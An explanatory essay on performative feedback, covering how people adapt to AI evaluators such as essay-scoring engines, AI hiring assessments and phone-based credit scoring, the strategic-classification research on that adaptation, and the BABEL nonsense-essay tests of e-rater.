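# Performative feedback: how people adapting to AI evaluators can entrench the evaluators' criteria

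## What happens when people adapt to the thing that judges them

An evaluator is any system that scores, ranks or selects people or their work. Examiners and hiring managers are evaluators, and increasingly so is software. AI systems grade essays, screen job applications, order the posts in a feed and review research papers. People who expect to face an evaluator tend to find out what it rewards and change what they do. Performative feedback occurs when somebody later uses this changed behaviour as evidence to check the evaluator or build the next one. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a performative utterance is a sentence, such as "I promise", that does something in the world instead of describing it.

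Suppose developers train an engine to score school essays using essays that teachers have already marked. The better essays happened to contain longer words, so the engine gives points for long words. Students work this out, and their teachers, whose schools depend on the scores, begin to teach lists of impressive vocabulary. Some years later, the developers train a new version on more recent essays. By then, the diligent students are the ones who have learned the lists, and the teachers who mark the essays are used to this style. Long words predict high marks at least as reliably as before, so the developers have good reason to think that rewarding long words was right from the start.

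The first half of that story is ordinary classroom experience. In 2008 a school district in Santa Clarita, California, gave its fourth-graders the program MY Access! to practise writing essays. The district's technology director recalled in THE Journal's *The Surprising Truth About Writing Auto-Graders* (2013) that pupils soon learned to raise their scores with "million-dollar words". A teacher writing for the Ohio Education Association used to tell students to open their state test essays with something to wake up a tired human reader, but now has to teach them how a computer might evaluate their writing. The second half, in which developers build a new engine from essays that students wrote for the old one, is hypothetical.

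The loop has the same parts in other settings. People respond to the evaluator, and their responses change the data, so the essays, applications or posts written after it arrives differ from those written before. Somebody then retrains the evaluator on the changed data or checks it against them. Meanwhile, the responses spread through habits, lessons and advice to people who have never dealt with the evaluator. The criteria also become harder to change, because new ones would waste what students, teachers and textbook publishers have put into the old ones. This added difficulty is called entrenchment when it comes from people having adapted to the criteria.

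Machine learning researchers have studied the middle of the loop as performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the outcomes or data it is about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, describes it as a cycle in which a deployed model influences its surroundings, the surroundings produce different data, and that data is used in the next round of training.

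### Where an AI evaluator gets its criteria

An evaluator's criteria are whatever it in fact rewards, whether or not anybody chose them. In AI systems they come from three places.

The oldest method is to fit the evaluator to human scores. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe how developers of essay engines usually did this. The developers had as many human raters as possible score a few hundred essays on one question. They then searched the features that a computer can count for those that best predicted the human scores, and combined these in a statistical formula. Nobody has to say what good writing is, because the formula is chosen to reproduce what the raters did, including any habits they would not defend. Attali and Burstein were uneasy about this, and designed their version of e-rater, the engine of the American testing organisation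 ETS, around a small set of features recognisable as parts of writing, with the option of letting experts set the weights.

Feeds, search pages and shops instead mostly fit their models to people's behaviour, such as what they clicked, watched or bought. A video recommender's criteria are the features that correlated with clicks in its records, and the feedback starts on the first day. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that if the model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the site displays it prominently, which itself makes a click more likely. The site then records the click as a success.

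The third source is a general language model. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare pieces of work, often without any training for that task. A school might ask one to mark an essay from one to six for clarity and use of evidence. The prompt names these qualities, but what counts as clear comes from the model's training, first on a large body of text and then, typically, on ratings of its answers. The criteria therefore depend partly on a prompt that anyone can edit and partly on a model that the school did not train and cannot inspect. Switching to another model may change what earns a high mark, even if the prompt stays the same.

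These differences affect how adapted behaviour feeds back into the evaluator. A click-trained ranker can absorb it almost continuously. An essay-scoring engine absorbs it when somebody collects and scores a new batch of essays. The path is longer and harder to trace with an LLM judge. A developer may train a later model on newer text, some of it written with such models in mind, or a user may rewrite the judge's prompt after reading a lot of adapted work.

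### Proxies, gaming and improvement

All three kinds of evaluator rely on proxies, which are measurable features that stand in for the quality one cares about. Essay length, for example, can stand in for fluency. Essay-scoring researchers, as Attali and Burstein note, call an intrinsic quality such as diction a "trin" and the feature a computer measures in its place a "prox." Proxies can work well enough that scores based only on essay length, Attali and Burstein report, agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other. They add that such a system is clearly not valid, and the problem becomes obvious once students know how it works, because anyone can pad an essay.

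Padding is a form of gaming, which is adaptation that raises the score without raising the quality it stands for. In *Essay Grading Goes Digital*, Manzo (2017) describes seventh-graders in Irvine, California, who found that a grading program gave higher scores for certain predictable words and phrases, whatever the quality of the work. They called this "schmoozing". For credit and hiring, *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) gives as examples opening extra credit lines and cosmetically editing a résumé. Improvement is adaptation that raises the score by raising the quality. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), for example, a student studies, learns the material and so does better on the test.

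A score doesn't show whether people have improved or have only changed the features being scored, and theorists have disagreed about which to assume. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when the people being judged know the rule and can spend effort or money to change their features. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes the classical version of the theory as assuming that these changes never affect a person's real qualifications. The paper instead assumes that people who change their features become as likely to be qualified as those who had the same features all along. In the case of the essay engine, the classical assumption implies that a student who swaps in long words is exactly as good a writer as before, while the paper's assumption implies that the student becomes as likely to be a good writer as students who used long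 words unprompted.

In an NPR report on automated grading, relayed by the Caffeinated Rage blog post *would you want your students essays graded by computers* (2018), a senior research scientist at ETS came close to the second view. The scientist argued that someone who pays attention to everything the system measures and works it into an essay is no longer gaming the system: "that's good writing." A critic in the same post calls the remark horrifying, because software that cannot tell good writing from baloney should not be used to define it. The scientist would be right if the measured features caused good writing or together constituted it, but the critic has the better case if they only tend to accompany it.

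Whether people improve when they adapt to a rule is a causal question, and often a difficult one. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) gives the example of an employer who rewards punctuality in order to get more productive staff. Suppose punctual employees have always been the productive ones. The reward raises output only if arriving on time makes people produce more. If both traits come from something else, such as conscientiousness, more employees will arrive on time but output will stay the same. The paper proves that designing a rule that brings about improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal problem. Records from before the rule may show that the two traits go together without showing why.

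Adaptation can itself supply the missing evidence. *Gaming Helps!* considers a decision-maker who does not know at first which features matter and learns this from people's strategic changes. If people raise a feature and the outcome does not improve, the feature was only a proxy. This test requires a measure of the outcome that is independent of the score. Gaming can also benefit the evaluator. In the setting of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, some qualified applicants look worse on paper than they are, and a firm gains by leaving them room to game their features.

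### Four older ideas

Social scientists had described much of this long before AI evaluators existed. The best-known term is the sociologist Robert Merton's "self-fulfilling prophecy", a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagines a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. Enough of them believe it and queue for their money that the bank fails, because no bank can pay everyone at once. Merton was most concerned that the prophet would then cite the failure as proof of having been right all along, a result he called a "reign of error".

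Merton's second case is closer to an evaluator because it involves a selection rule. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, many of the excluded workers were unemployed, and employers facing strikes were among the few who would hire them, so the unionists could see the strikebreaking for themselves. Merton had evidence that the exclusion came first, but only because some unions had since admitted Black workers. In those industries, Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared.

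Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. His original formulation, given in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something. Most people know the version from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts students' success using the number of books in the family home, since families that value learning tend to own more of them. When parents hear of this and buy books, the number becomes a weaker indicator of how much a family values learning.

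Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more weight officials put on a number in decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell's example was an experiment in Texarkana around 1970, in which private contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to the pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to particular test items. The scores stopped measuring attainment, which is Goodhart's point, and the children also lost the teaching they should have had.

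Sociologists use a broader term, reactivity, for any change people make because someone is measuring them. It covers both cheating and honest effort, and it can happen even when the measure is good. Strathern describes how universities acquired a new "apparatus of expectations and technologies" under national scrutiny of their teaching and research, and argues that audit "does more than monitor". The Ohio teacher's lessons are also an example of reactivity, though nobody has broken a rule or tried to fool anyone.

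### Loops that reinforce themselves and loops that defeat themselves

Adaptation has opposite effects in Merton's prophecy and Goodhart's law. The bank rumour looked better founded the longer people acted on it. This is a self-reinforcing loop, in which adaptation makes the evaluator's criteria look more justified over time. Goodhart's law describes a self-defeating loop, in which adaptation makes the measure useless and so gives people a reason to replace it. The count of books, for example, became less useful the more parents responded to it. Merton mentioned this second possibility too, in a footnote on what he called the "suicidal prophecy".

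Predictive software can produce both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast a video recommendation, which helps cause the click it predicts, with a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto a quiet road until it becomes busy. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the drivers are not manipulating anything, so this kind of feedback is broader than Goodhart's law. Fybish and Susnjak give hospital examples of both. In one, a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies. In the other, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays well, so the prediction turns out to be wrong, as the hospital wanted.

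When people adapt to an evaluator, whether its criterion survives depends on whether the evidence used to check it has shifted along with their behavior, not just on whether they are gaming the measure or improving. Suppose students pad their essays with long words and write no better for it. If the testing company compares its engine's scores with how well the same students write at university three years later, the scores will predict less than they used to, and the company will have a reason to drop the criterion. If it instead compares the scores with marks from teachers who have come to expect long words, agreement will stay high and the criterion will survive.

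A self-reinforcing loop can also form around criteria that may be partly right, whereas Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires a belief that was false to begin with. If learning more words does make students better writers, the engine's criterion will rightly look more justified. From inside the loop, it can be hard to distinguish this case from one in which the markers' tastes have drifted. The central question about performative feedback is which kind of loop forms around an AI evaluator, and under what conditions.

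Gaming can force developers to revise an evaluator while leaving its criteria in place. An official quoted in a post on Diane Ravitch's blog, *robo grading student essays is garbage* (2018), conceded that students are "very creative" in fooling essay engines and said that developers continually update the programs to flag new tricks. These revisions are narrow, because a filter that catches one trick can leave the engine rewarding long words as much as it did before.

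## How people respond to an AI evaluator: guessing, gaming and improving

People who face an AI evaluator often know only that it is an AI. An employer may announce that software will assess applications but not what it looks for. The European Union's AI Act, an Illinois law on AI video interviews and New York City's Local Law 144 all require organisations to disclose this kind of assessment, so more applicants now know about it, but they still have to guess at the criteria.

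Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) studied what people guess about an AI evaluator's criteria, and whether they act on those guesses, in *AI assessment changes human behavior*. Across twelve studies with 13,342 participants, most of them recruited online, people presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI was judging them. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

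### What people think an AI wants

In one of the experiments, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached a task. Half read that an AI would assess them, and half that a person would. None were told what the task was. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how far they would approach it analytically, for instance by figuring things out logically, and how far they would go by feeling. Those facing the AI rated themselves higher on analysis, averaging 6.00 against 5.59 for those facing a person, and lower on intuition, averaging 4.20 against 4.82.

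People lose nothing by slightly adjusting a rating like this, so a later study made participants choose between attributes, with something at stake. The researchers invited 1,789 people to apply for a real pool of research participants. Applicants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 18 for someone who mixes the two kinds evenly, and a lower total means the person presented themselves as more analytical. The median was 18 among people who expected a person to assess the ranking and 16 among those who expected an algorithm.

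The evidence from real job markets is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised the same event-planning job twice on the freelancing site Upwork, once with an AI assessor and once with a human one. The 278 freelancers who applied rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Applicants for the AI-assessed job averaged 4.41, and applicants for the human-assessed job averaged 4.02. The platform did not allow proper random assignment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In a separate survey of 1,421 applicants who had taken a recruitment company's game-based tests, those who more strongly suspected that an algorithm was assessing them also reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

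These shifts are modest, and in the ranking studies they were small by the usual statistical standards. They also seem to be widespread. In a sample representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, people who knew more about AI, used it more or liked it better shifted about as much as anybody else. Of the characteristics tested, only age made a statistically significant difference: younger people shifted more.

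Goergen and colleagues propose that the shift comes from a lay belief that AI gives weight to analysis and little to emotion or intuition. In the college experiment, participants thought the AI put more emphasis on analytical qualities than the human assessor would (5.79 against 4.19 on a seven-point scale), and those who believed this more strongly shifted further. This correlation can't establish that the belief causes the shift, so the researchers tried changing the belief.

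Two experiments used the same ranking task to test what happens when people question their expectations about what an algorithm is good at. In one, some participants first had to write down why those expectations might be wrong. They then described themselves much as people facing a human did, with a median of 20 in both groups, compared with 18 for people facing an AI without this exercise. In the other, some participants read that it was a misjudgment to think an algorithm could not process emotions and intuition, and had to give a reason why it might focus on them. This reversed the effect, giving a median of 21, compared with 20 for people facing a human and 19 for people facing an AI with no such message.

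A short writing exercise therefore changed how people presented themselves to an evaluator that had not changed. Participants had not been told its criteria, so they adapted to the ones they thought it used. Goergen and colleagues point out that their beliefs about the criteria may be wrong, since newer AI systems are getting better at detecting and interpreting emotion. An applicant who hides a talent for dealing with people may lose points with an evaluator that rewards it. Such beliefs can also skew data from the applications, even if no evaluator uses the supposed criteria, because applicants will appear more analytical than they are.

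A study by Goergen and colleagues gives an idea of how much this could matter for selection. Participants described their approach to tasks twice, at least four days apart, and for some of them the first round did not mention any assessment. The average analytical score in the first round was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI, so people also presented themselves as more analytical to a human, but to a lesser extent. The researchers then imagined an employer who wants candidates scoring above 6. With that cut-off, 27% of participants would get through only if an AI assessed them, and other cut-offs gave similar patterns. The 27% figure is probably too high as a forecast, because people's answers vary between sittings even when the assessor stays the same, and few employers select on a single self-rating. It does show that many candidates are close enough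 to a cut-off that being told an AI is assessing them can move them above it.

Many companies tell applicants that AI helps with the assessment but that a human makes the final decision. In the last study, with 2,370 participants, this wording removed only part of the effect. The median in the ranking task was 18 for AI alone, 19 for AI followed by a human, and 20 for a human alone. The effect may also extend beyond the analytical dimension. Exploratory measures suggested that people facing an AI play down their creativity, willingness to take risks and attention to ethical and social considerations.

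### When people know the rule

The theory of strategic classification deals with the opposite case, in which people know the criteria exactly. Moritz Hardt and three colleagues set out its standard model in *Strategic Classification* (2016). The evaluator publishes a rule *f*, which turns a person's features into an outcome. A person with features *x* can move to different features *x′* at a cost *c(x, x′)*, and picks the *x′* that maximizes *f(x′) − c(x, x′)*. So people change when the better outcome is worth more to them than the cost of changing. The evaluator anticipates this response when choosing *f*.

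A hypothetical entrance test has a pass mark of 60. Applicants who would score at least 60 without coaching are good enough for a place, and the others are not. A place is worth £1,000 to each applicant. Coaching adds ten points to anyone's score and teaches nothing useful. It costs most applicants £200, but a few would have to give up paid work to attend, so it would cost them £1,500. When coaching becomes available, people who would have scored between 50 and 59 buy it and pass. Because most applicants can add ten points cheaply, the examiners raise the pass mark to 70.

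| Score without coaching | Cost of coaching | Pass mark of 60 | Pass mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | £200 | Passes, spends nothing | Passes, spends nothing |
| 65 | £200 | Passes, spends nothing | Passes, spends £200 |
| 65 | £1,500 | Passes, spends nothing | Fails |
| 55 | £200 | Passes, spends £200 | Fails, spends nothing |

The higher mark keeps out the applicant on 55, as the examiners intended, but it harms qualified people with scores in the sixties. Most of them now pay £200 to prove what they could once prove for free, and those who face the higher cost lose the place. The examiners may never notice this harm. If many applicants are like the one on 55 and few can't afford coaching, the test makes fewer mistakes than before, and the £200 payments don't count as mistakes. The examiners also can't lower the mark back to 60 while coaching is on sale, because the unqualified applicants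 would start passing again.

Smitha Milli and colleagues studied this kind of burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019). *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* attributes part of the problem to theorists who do not separate gaming from improvement, which can make their rules "unduly conservative". If the coaching in the example had really taught the subject, the applicant who went from 55 to 65 would be good enough for the place, and a pass mark of 70 would wrongly exclude them.

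### Which effort a rule rewards

Designers can also try to steer people towards useful effort. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) models a person who divides limited effort among several activities. Each activity raises one or more features. The evaluator computes a score from these features but does not have information about how the person divided that effort.

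Suppose a student is preparing an essay for a scoring engine that measures length and argument. An hour of padding adds 3 to length. An hour of thinking adds 2 to argument and, because a fuller argument takes more words, 1 to length. If the engine multiplies argument by a weight *a* and length by a weight *l*, an hour of padding earns 3*l* points and an hour of thinking earns 2*a* + *l*. Thinking earns more only if *a* is larger than *l*. If length counts double, padding earns 6 points and thinking earns 4. If argument counts double, thinking earns 5 and padding earns 3. Changing the weights can therefore change how a student who wants a high mark spends the hour, even if the student's abilities and motives stay the same.

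Changing the weights will not always be enough, because the engine measures argument only by a proxy. Suppose it counts words like "therefore" and "however", and an hour spent adding them to the essay raises the argument feature by 4. Half an hour of adding these words and twenty minutes of padding would then give the student the same feature scores as an hour of thinking, with ten minutes left over. Whatever weights the developers choose, some mixture of tricks will earn more than thinking, so they would have to find a better way to measure argument.

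Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a rule that rewards higher features can get people to do the desired activity if and only if they can't replace it with others that use less effort and leave every feature at least as high. When such a rule exists, a weighted sum of the features is enough. The result also covers combinations of activities, and they give an efficient procedure for finding the weights.

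Their own example is a teacher who grades a test and some homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. An hour spent on ways to cheat on the test adds 3 points to the test score, and an hour spent looking up homework answers adds 3 to the homework score. Cheating is the faster way to raise either score alone, but matching what an hour of studying does for both takes 40 minutes of each kind of cheating, or 80 minutes in total. The teacher can therefore make studying the student's best choice by weighting the two scores correctly. If each kind of cheating added more than 4 points an hour, matching an hour of studying would take less than an hour, and no weighting would make studying the best choice.

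This suggests that evaluators with several features can be useful, provided that real quality raises many of them at once and each trick raises only one. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a review site that ranks restaurants by their ratings and by how many people visit. An owner can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food raises both ratings and visits. The argument is weaker when one trick raises every feature, as a well-made template might for an essay.

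Some of the effort a rule encourages is neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's work on a child-welfare risk-assessment tool whose features include a family's past use of public services such as food stamps and public housing. Eubanks argues that the tool could lead families to avoid help they need for fear of being labelled high-risk. These families would lower their risk scores but be worse off.

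The model assumes that people choose the best use of their effort, which requires them to know the rule. If Goergen and colleagues are right about how people guess, a carefully balanced set of weights will have little effect on applicants who have never seen it and think the software rewards something else. Kleinberg and Raghavan observe that when a rule is secret, people can still work out parts of it by watching its decisions, and insiders who already know how the system works have an advantage.

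### Knowing what would count as improvement

The teacher in the classroom example knows that studying, unlike copying, produces learning. Designers of real evaluators often don't know which behaviors produce the results they want, like the employer who rewards punctuality without knowing whether it makes staff productive. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* illustrates this with a software company that scores applicants partly on their open-source contributions. Applicants hear about it and contribute more, which may or may not make them better engineers.

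The paper distinguishes gaming from improvement by the average change a rule causes in people's true quality, which is their quality after responding to the rule minus what it would have been without the rule. The rule encourages improvement if this average is positive and gaming otherwise. The comparison is like the one researchers make in a medical trial between how patients did with a drug and how they would have done without it. People can game a rule in this sense without doing anything wrong. The paper cites work by Jenna Burrell and colleagues, who argue that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling a rule that judges them.

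The paper shows that "reward only features that cause quality, never those that merely result from it" is too simple a rule. Even if contributions were purely a result of skill, rewarding them would still produce better engineers if faking a good contribution were harder than learning to write one. What people do depends on how hard each option is as well as on what causes quality, so designers need to know both.

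The paper's proof that designers cannot avoid the causal question starts with a hypothetical machine for designing good incentives. Given records of people's features and quality, and how hard each feature is for them to change, the machine produces a rule that makes people improve or reports that none exists. Suppose the records show that two traits, such as contributions and skill, are directly linked, but not which one influences the other. We can then tell the machine that people can change only their contributions, and ask it for a rule that raises skill. If contributions build skill, the machine will find such a rule. If skill leads to contributions, changing contributions does nothing for skill, so the machine will report that no rule exists. Its answer therefore reveals the direction of the influence. Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the causal structure of the whole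 set of traits, which in general cannot be determined from the records alone.

Anyone who reliably designs rules that improve people must therefore have learned something about causes. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect, which holds in a broad class of models but not in all. Designers can learn about causes by running experiments, such as paying a random group of engineers to contribute and testing their skills afterwards. But most AI evaluators learn their criteria from past records, so developers often cannot tell whether people who adapt to these evaluators will get better at anything.

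### A field experiment in Kenya

All of this theory depends on assumptions about what people can change and how hard it is for them to change it, and researchers have rarely measured either. One exception is an experiment in Kenya, where phone apps offer loans and score borrowers on how they use their phones. At the time, about 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this type. Borrowers have reasons to learn what raises their scores. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

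For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a similar app and installed it on the phones of 1,557 people in Nairobi. It recorded more than 1,000 features, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations did not allow the researchers to make loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them. One weekly message offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if the app classified the participant as a high earner. Others offered money for different classifications, such as being intelligent. The researchers could check each prediction against a survey that participants had answered when they joined.

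Before testing any predictions, the researchers measured how hard it was to change each behaviour. In some weeks they recorded how people normally used their phones, without paying for any particular behaviour. In others they paid directly for a randomly chosen behaviour, at a rate such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), describes how they also ran focus groups to find the easiest tricks and discussed ways of changing behaviour with participants as they joined. They wanted to imitate the knowledge borrowers would pick up over a longer period.

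Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. These differences between people cause most of the loss in predictive accuracy. If everyone could add ten texts a week with the same effort, everyone would, and the app could subtract ten. Björkegren and colleagues note that its predictions would remain accurate, even though people would be wasting effort. But if some people add thirty texts and others add none, the app cannot distinguish people who normally text a lot from people who are good at gaming.

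The researchers used the measured costs to build "strategy-robust" rules. In their model, a person's behaviour under a rule is their natural behaviour plus a shift that grows with the weight on that behaviour and shrinks with the cost of changing it. A standard method chooses the weights that best predict income from natural behaviour. The robust method chooses the weights that best predict income after people have responded to them. In the income rule, the standard method rewarded outgoing calls, penalised outgoing texts and gave a little credit for incoming texts. The robust version kept nearly all the weight on outgoing calls, cut the penalty on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

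In the final stage, participants faced either a standard or a robust rule, and either saw the rule or did not. Those who saw it got a plain-language formula, which gave the number of shillings added or deducted for every ten calls or texts, and sliders to calculate what they would earn. According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, nobody who had seen the rule for a characteristic later received a challenge about that characteristic with the rule hidden.

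With standard rules, the typical error in the payments rose 23%, from $3.78 when the rule was hidden to $4.64 when participants could see it. Robust rules that participants could see had a typical error of $4.13, which was 9.3% higher than with hidden standard rules. Anticipating people's responses therefore recovered about 59% of the accuracy lost through disclosure, though the standard error on that figure is nearly 19 percentage points. The robust rules had looked slightly worse on the undisturbed data from the ordinary weeks, so a developer who compared the two kinds only on existing records would have chosen the standard rules, which were less accurate once disclosed.

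Here, adaptation weakened the evaluator, as Goodhart's law predicts. Björkegren and colleagues could detect this because they had recorded each person's income before offering any rewards. A lender must wait to learn whether a borrower repays, and many evaluators are never checked against an independent measure.

Participants who could not see the rule had to guess, like the applicants in the experiments by Goergen and colleagues, but here their guesses could be compared with a real rule. Across all the hidden rules, 61.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the opposite direction to the one rewarded. In the high-earner challenge, people tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, although the rule rewarded more calls and fewer texts. Most of the estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant individually, but 21.1% were significant in the wrong direction and 14.0%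 in the right one. When participants could see the rule, about three-quarters of the estimated changes went in the right direction.

So secrecy protected the standard rules from most of the damage, but people still changed their behaviour to suit the rule they imagined.

These numbers may not hold elsewhere. Phone use predicted people's characteristics poorly even before anyone tried to influence the app, accounting for only about 3% of the variation in income. Robust rules have a clear advantage across the pooled challenges, but for income alone the difference ($3.48 against $3.68) is well within the margin of error. Each challenge also lasted a week, whereas real borrowers can spend months learning from each other.

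The method also treats all adaptation as gaming. Björkegren and colleagues say their model leaves out behaviour that affects the outcome itself, such as studying for an exam. That is reasonable when texts are used to predict income, since sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer. In a school, the same approach could do harm. If students can easily improve a feature by learning, the method might reduce the feature's weight because it is easy to change, when the teacher ought to increase it.

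Measuring the costs took months of payments to hundreds of people, which few employers or schools could copy, so the researchers tried asking people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. The online appendix uses the model to predict how well rules built on these answers and rules built on the experimental costs would perform if participants could see them. For income, the survey-based rule was predicted to achieve about four-fifths of the experimental rule's improvement over the standard rule. For intelligence, it was predicted to achieve none, but even the experimental rule was expected to improve only slightly on the standard one.

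## Automated essay scoring and the templates written for it

In 1966 the education researcher Ellis Page reported that a computer could produce essay scores indistinguishable from those of human raters. Companies built products on the idea in the 1990s, and ETS has used e-rater since 1999. Students and coaches have had decades to work out what scoring programs reward, and some of the companies have published accounts of how they responded to those efforts.

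### How e-rater turns an essay into a score

Attali and Burstein describe how the 2006 version of e-rater begins by measuring ten features of an essay. Four are error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. The program finds likely grammar errors by looking for pairs of neighbouring words that are much rarer in a large collection of edited text than expected. Two features describe structure. The program, trained on essays labelled by hand, labels passages as a thesis, a main idea, a supporting idea or a conclusion. It then measures how far the essay falls short of a standard five-paragraph plan and how long its parts are on average. Two more features are the rarity and the length of the words. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays on the same question already scored by human raters. None of the ten features measures whether a claim is true or whether an argument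 holds together.

Next, the program puts the features on a common scale, takes a weighted average and converts the result to the six-point scale that human raters use. For example, an invented engine might give organisation 50% of the weight, grammar 30% and word length 20%. If an essay is one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average for organisation, average for grammar and two standard deviations above average for word length, its weighted average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9.

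The developers then rescale these averages to have the same mean and standard deviation as a human rater's scores. Suppose the human scores have a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.3, roughly as in Attali and Burstein's data, and the engine's weighted averages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The essay is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so it scores 3.7 + 1.5 × 1.3 = 5.65, which rounds to 6. With words of average length, it would have scored 4.8, which rounds to 5.

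The weights usually come from regression, a statistical method that fits the formula to human raters' scores. In e-rater, the two structural features received the most weight, while the two that depend on the question's own vocabulary averaged only 15% combined. Attali and Burstein found that one fixed set of weights, used for every test, matched the raters about as well as weights fitted to each question, so ETS didn't have to build a new model for every topic. It also meant that a structure and style that scored well on one question would probably score well on another, unless a separate check flagged the essay as off topic.

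### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

Attali and Burstein tested e-rater on more than 25,000 essays, each of which two people had scored. They fitted e-rater to one person's scores and compared its scores with the other person's. In every testing programme but one, e-rater agreed with the second person at least as well as the first person did.

Essay length alone also comes close to matching human raters' scores, so a formula can agree with the raters while measuring very little. The larger problem is that most essays in the comparison came from people who were trying to write well, and in their essays long words, full paragraphs and sensible arguments tend to occur together. The sample has hardly any essays with long words but no sense, so regression can't establish what such an essay should score, though the formula will still give it a score.

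Attali and Burstein knew of this objection, that the computer may succeed only while everybody writes in good faith. Page and a colleague had called it the "defensive" objection. Attali and Burstein found just one published study that tested it directly. In that study, ETS asked experts to write essays that would fool an earlier version of e-rater. The experts found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low, and they could fool the program just by repeating the same paragraphs.

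Attali and Burstein therefore thought it better to check essay scores against other evidence of how well people write. They knew of two studies that had done so. In one, the engine's scores matched the other evidence about as well as human scores did. In the other, e-rater's scores matched it somewhat less well than human scores did.

### Nonsense essays and a detector for them

In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and three undergraduates wrote a program to show how little an engine's score could depend on meaning. They called it BABEL, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, and based it largely on the features that Attali and Burstein had published. The user enters up to three keywords, and BABEL produces an essay of long, rare words in mostly grammatical but meaningless sentences. Perelman's *BABEL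 Generator* reproduces an essay about careers that contains the sentence "The reply to this query is that knowledge is vehemently and boisterously contemporary."

The team tried BABEL on the four engines it could access: e-rater, LightSide, the edX engine EASE and My Access, the program the Santa Clarita fourth-graders had used. All four gave the nonsense high scores. The team could not test Pearson's engine. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that a Pearson executive turned down a reporter's request for access because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

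The most detailed results are for e-rater, which Perelman tested through a paid practice site for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to graduate school. Sixteen of the 38 BABEL essays that scored above 0 got the top mark of 6, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4. Length seems to have helped, since 14 of the 16 top-scoring essays had 950 to 999 words, while the four that got a 4 all had fewer than 540. Another essay got a 0 because it was over the word limit.

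The experiment shows how e-rater would score essays on its own. A candidate would have found it harder to get these marks in the real GRE, where a trained person also scores each essay. If the two scores differ much, ETS brings in a second person and ignores e-rater's score.

ETS replied four years later. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 questions from ETS tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A 2016 version, with new features such as a measure of coherence, gave many of them a 3, though on one task the scores did not change. Cahill and colleagues concede that even the lower scores were much higher than the essays deserved.

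They then trained a detector to distinguish BABEL essays from ordinary essays with similar e-rater scores, using the features that e-rater already computed. It classified all 41,260 essays in the test set correctly. The task was easy because BABEL's vocabulary is so strange that the two groups did not overlap on e-rater's measure of rare words. A more useful test was whether the detector would wrongly flag essays by real candidates. It flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real tests, according to the paper's table (the abstract gives 76, which is the count for one of the five tasks). Human raters had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest score or no score.

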